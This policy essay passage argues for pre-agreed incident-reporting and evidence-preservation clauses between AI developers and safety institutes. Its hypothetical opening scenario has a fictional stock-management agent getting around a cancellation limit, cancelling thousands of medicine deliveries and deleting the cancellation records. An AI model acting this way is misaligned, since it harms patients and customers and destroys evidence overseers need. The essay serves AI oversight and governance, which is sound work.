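Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, sells an agent that manages stock for medicine wholesalers. At 9 p.m. in London (4 p.m. in Washington), the agent is clearing a backlog of orders for a wholesaler in Leeds and another in Ohio. It gets around a limit on cancellations, cancels thousands of deliveries and deletes the cancellation records. Larkfield has memoranda with both institutes much like the published ones. It deletes most conversations after 30 days, and under its contract with the Leeds wholesaler, it stores none.

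**Under present terms**

In the first hour, the Leeds warehouse manager phones Larkfield's customer support. An engineer stops the agent, rewrites its system prompt and restarts it without keeping a copy of the old set-up. Nobody calls the government, because no term in the memoranda requires them to.

On day 1 the Ohio wholesaler complains too, and Larkfield realises that the two failures are connected. Its lawyers advise it to notify the White House task force, which has demanded immediate disclosure. The lawyers spend Saturday deciding what the notice should contain. The UK institute learns of the missing deliveries from a newspaper, after pharmacists have been improvising for a day.

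By day 3, a Monday, the UK institute has asked for the logs. Larkfield is willing to share them, but its data protection team wants an agreement first. The US institute asks whether it is in charge, and gets no clear answer from the task force. Both wholesalers have hired lawyers, and Larkfield tells its engineers to route every question through the legal department.

In week 2 the institutes buy access to the agent and try to reproduce the failure, but they can't because Larkfield has changed the prompt. In a blog post, the company blames ambiguous instructions. No patient has been seriously harmed, so this is not a critical safety incident under California's law and Larkfield doesn't have to report it to the state.

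By month 3, Larkfield's lawyers are holding the Ohio logs for the lawsuit and won't release them. Records of other customers' sessions, which might have shown the agent testing the same limit weeks earlier, are gone. Larkfield's blog post may be correct, but it is the only account of the cause.

**With the clauses**

The warehouse manager makes the same call, and the engineer again stops the agent first. This time the on-duty security officer declares an event at 9.40 p.m. Deletion stops for all customers of the product, and the engineer copies the old set-up before changing the prompt.

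On Saturday morning both duty officers have a five-line notice, and each wholesaler knows about the other. The British officer calls the health service, which starts moving insulin between pharmacies. This is the most useful step in the case, and it requires no investigation.

On day 3, two engineers take the institutes' teams through the Ohio logs under the data sharing agreement signed in advance. The Leeds investigation goes less well because Larkfield never stored the prompts or the reasoning trace, so investigators have only the wholesaler's own records of its instructions and the missing orders.

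In week 2 the teams rerun the preserved version 1,000 times, and the agent gets round its limit in 37 runs. It still does so in four runs with the new prompt. Larkfield, which had believed the problem was fixed, withdraws the feature. The lead investigator asks in writing for training records, and Larkfield disputes the need for them. A White House official then asks the company to send everything to Washington before London. Larkfield tells the UK institute the next day, as it promised in the clause, but complies with the request for a week, a delay the clause doesn't prevent.

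The report comes out on day 90 with two marked redactions. The lead investigator states that the one about training hides something important. Larkfield's reply is attached. A month later, the Ohio wholesaler's lawyers subpoena the institute's interview notes, and a judge will have to decide whether the lawyers get them.

### Objections

Companies may refuse to sign, but there is some precedent for cooperation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that frontier developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities, though its use in practice is unclear. This is a limited precedent, because telling competitors about outside threats is easier than disclosing your own mistakes to a government. An institute could probably get notice, preservation and drills signed first, since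 they demand little of a company and help it in its own crisis. Training records and limits on redaction will take much longer, and some developers may never agree to them.

Hoefer raises the harder problem that a candid report becomes more sensitive as it becomes more useful. An account of what engineers knew and when would help prevent the next failure, but it could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor just as much. The clause on the use of information reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and an agreement shouldn't remove it entirely, because the people an agent has harmed have a fair claim to the facts. A reasonable agreement would protect what engineers tell the investigators and leave the underlying logs available to the courts.

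The objection that a non-binding promise fails when it is most needed is largely right. A developer facing ruin will not hand over damaging messages just to comply with a memorandum. That is a reason to put the most important duties in the custodian's contract and the engineers' employment terms, which a court can enforce, and to make them take effect in the first 48 hours, before the company knows how bad the news is. The access and publication clauses depend much more on reputation, but outsiders could at least see a breach of a specific signed term more easily than a failure to "collaborate".

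Company engineers may also steer the findings, even unintentionally, or leave out evidence, as Boeing did with its study of the 747. Checking the findings against the victims' records would help, as would keeping a sealed copy that the engineers can't revise. The analysis also needs to be independent. If investigators use the developer's own model to read transcripts, as METR's team did, they could repeat the analysis with another developer's model and examine where the results differ. They would still rely on the company's staff to explain its systems, as investigators of complicated machines generally do.

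Governments might misuse the access they are given. A hostile administration could declare an event as a pretext to search a company's files, or an intelligence agency could take an interest in users' conversations. In CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, a panel recorded in August discussed, among other topics, how to prevent abuse of incident reporting. The trigger clause above is vulnerable to abuse because the institute can declare an event without the developer's consent. One remedy is to let the developer appeal to an outside reviewer within three days. During the appeal, preservation would continue but access would be on hold. The institute should also log every record its staff open and let the developer see the log afterwards. These protections are thin for a user whose private conversation ends up in a file, which is another reason to release other customers' sessions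 last.

A statute would clearly be better than pre-agreed terms at compelling developers to cooperate. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition wrote to the Trump administration to ask for an independent investigation, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board that can compel documents and testimony. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury, whereas California's law requires one. The Hugging Face breach would therefore be much more likely to meet the bill's definition than California's. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with four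 cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

A statute can also fail because its wording is unclear. The EU has had a reporting duty since 2025, but LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The company has also not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. Legislators who had seen a few real incidents handled under agreed terms would know better which definitions work and which deadlines companies can meet.

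Britain's inspection clause and any American bill will take time to pass, and the agencies will then need time to hire inspectors, but the institutes can ask developers this month for a duty officer's phone number and a promise to preserve evidence. If ministers or Congress later make such terms compulsory, engineers and investigators will already have worked together, and any company that refused to sign will have given legislators a good argument for the law.
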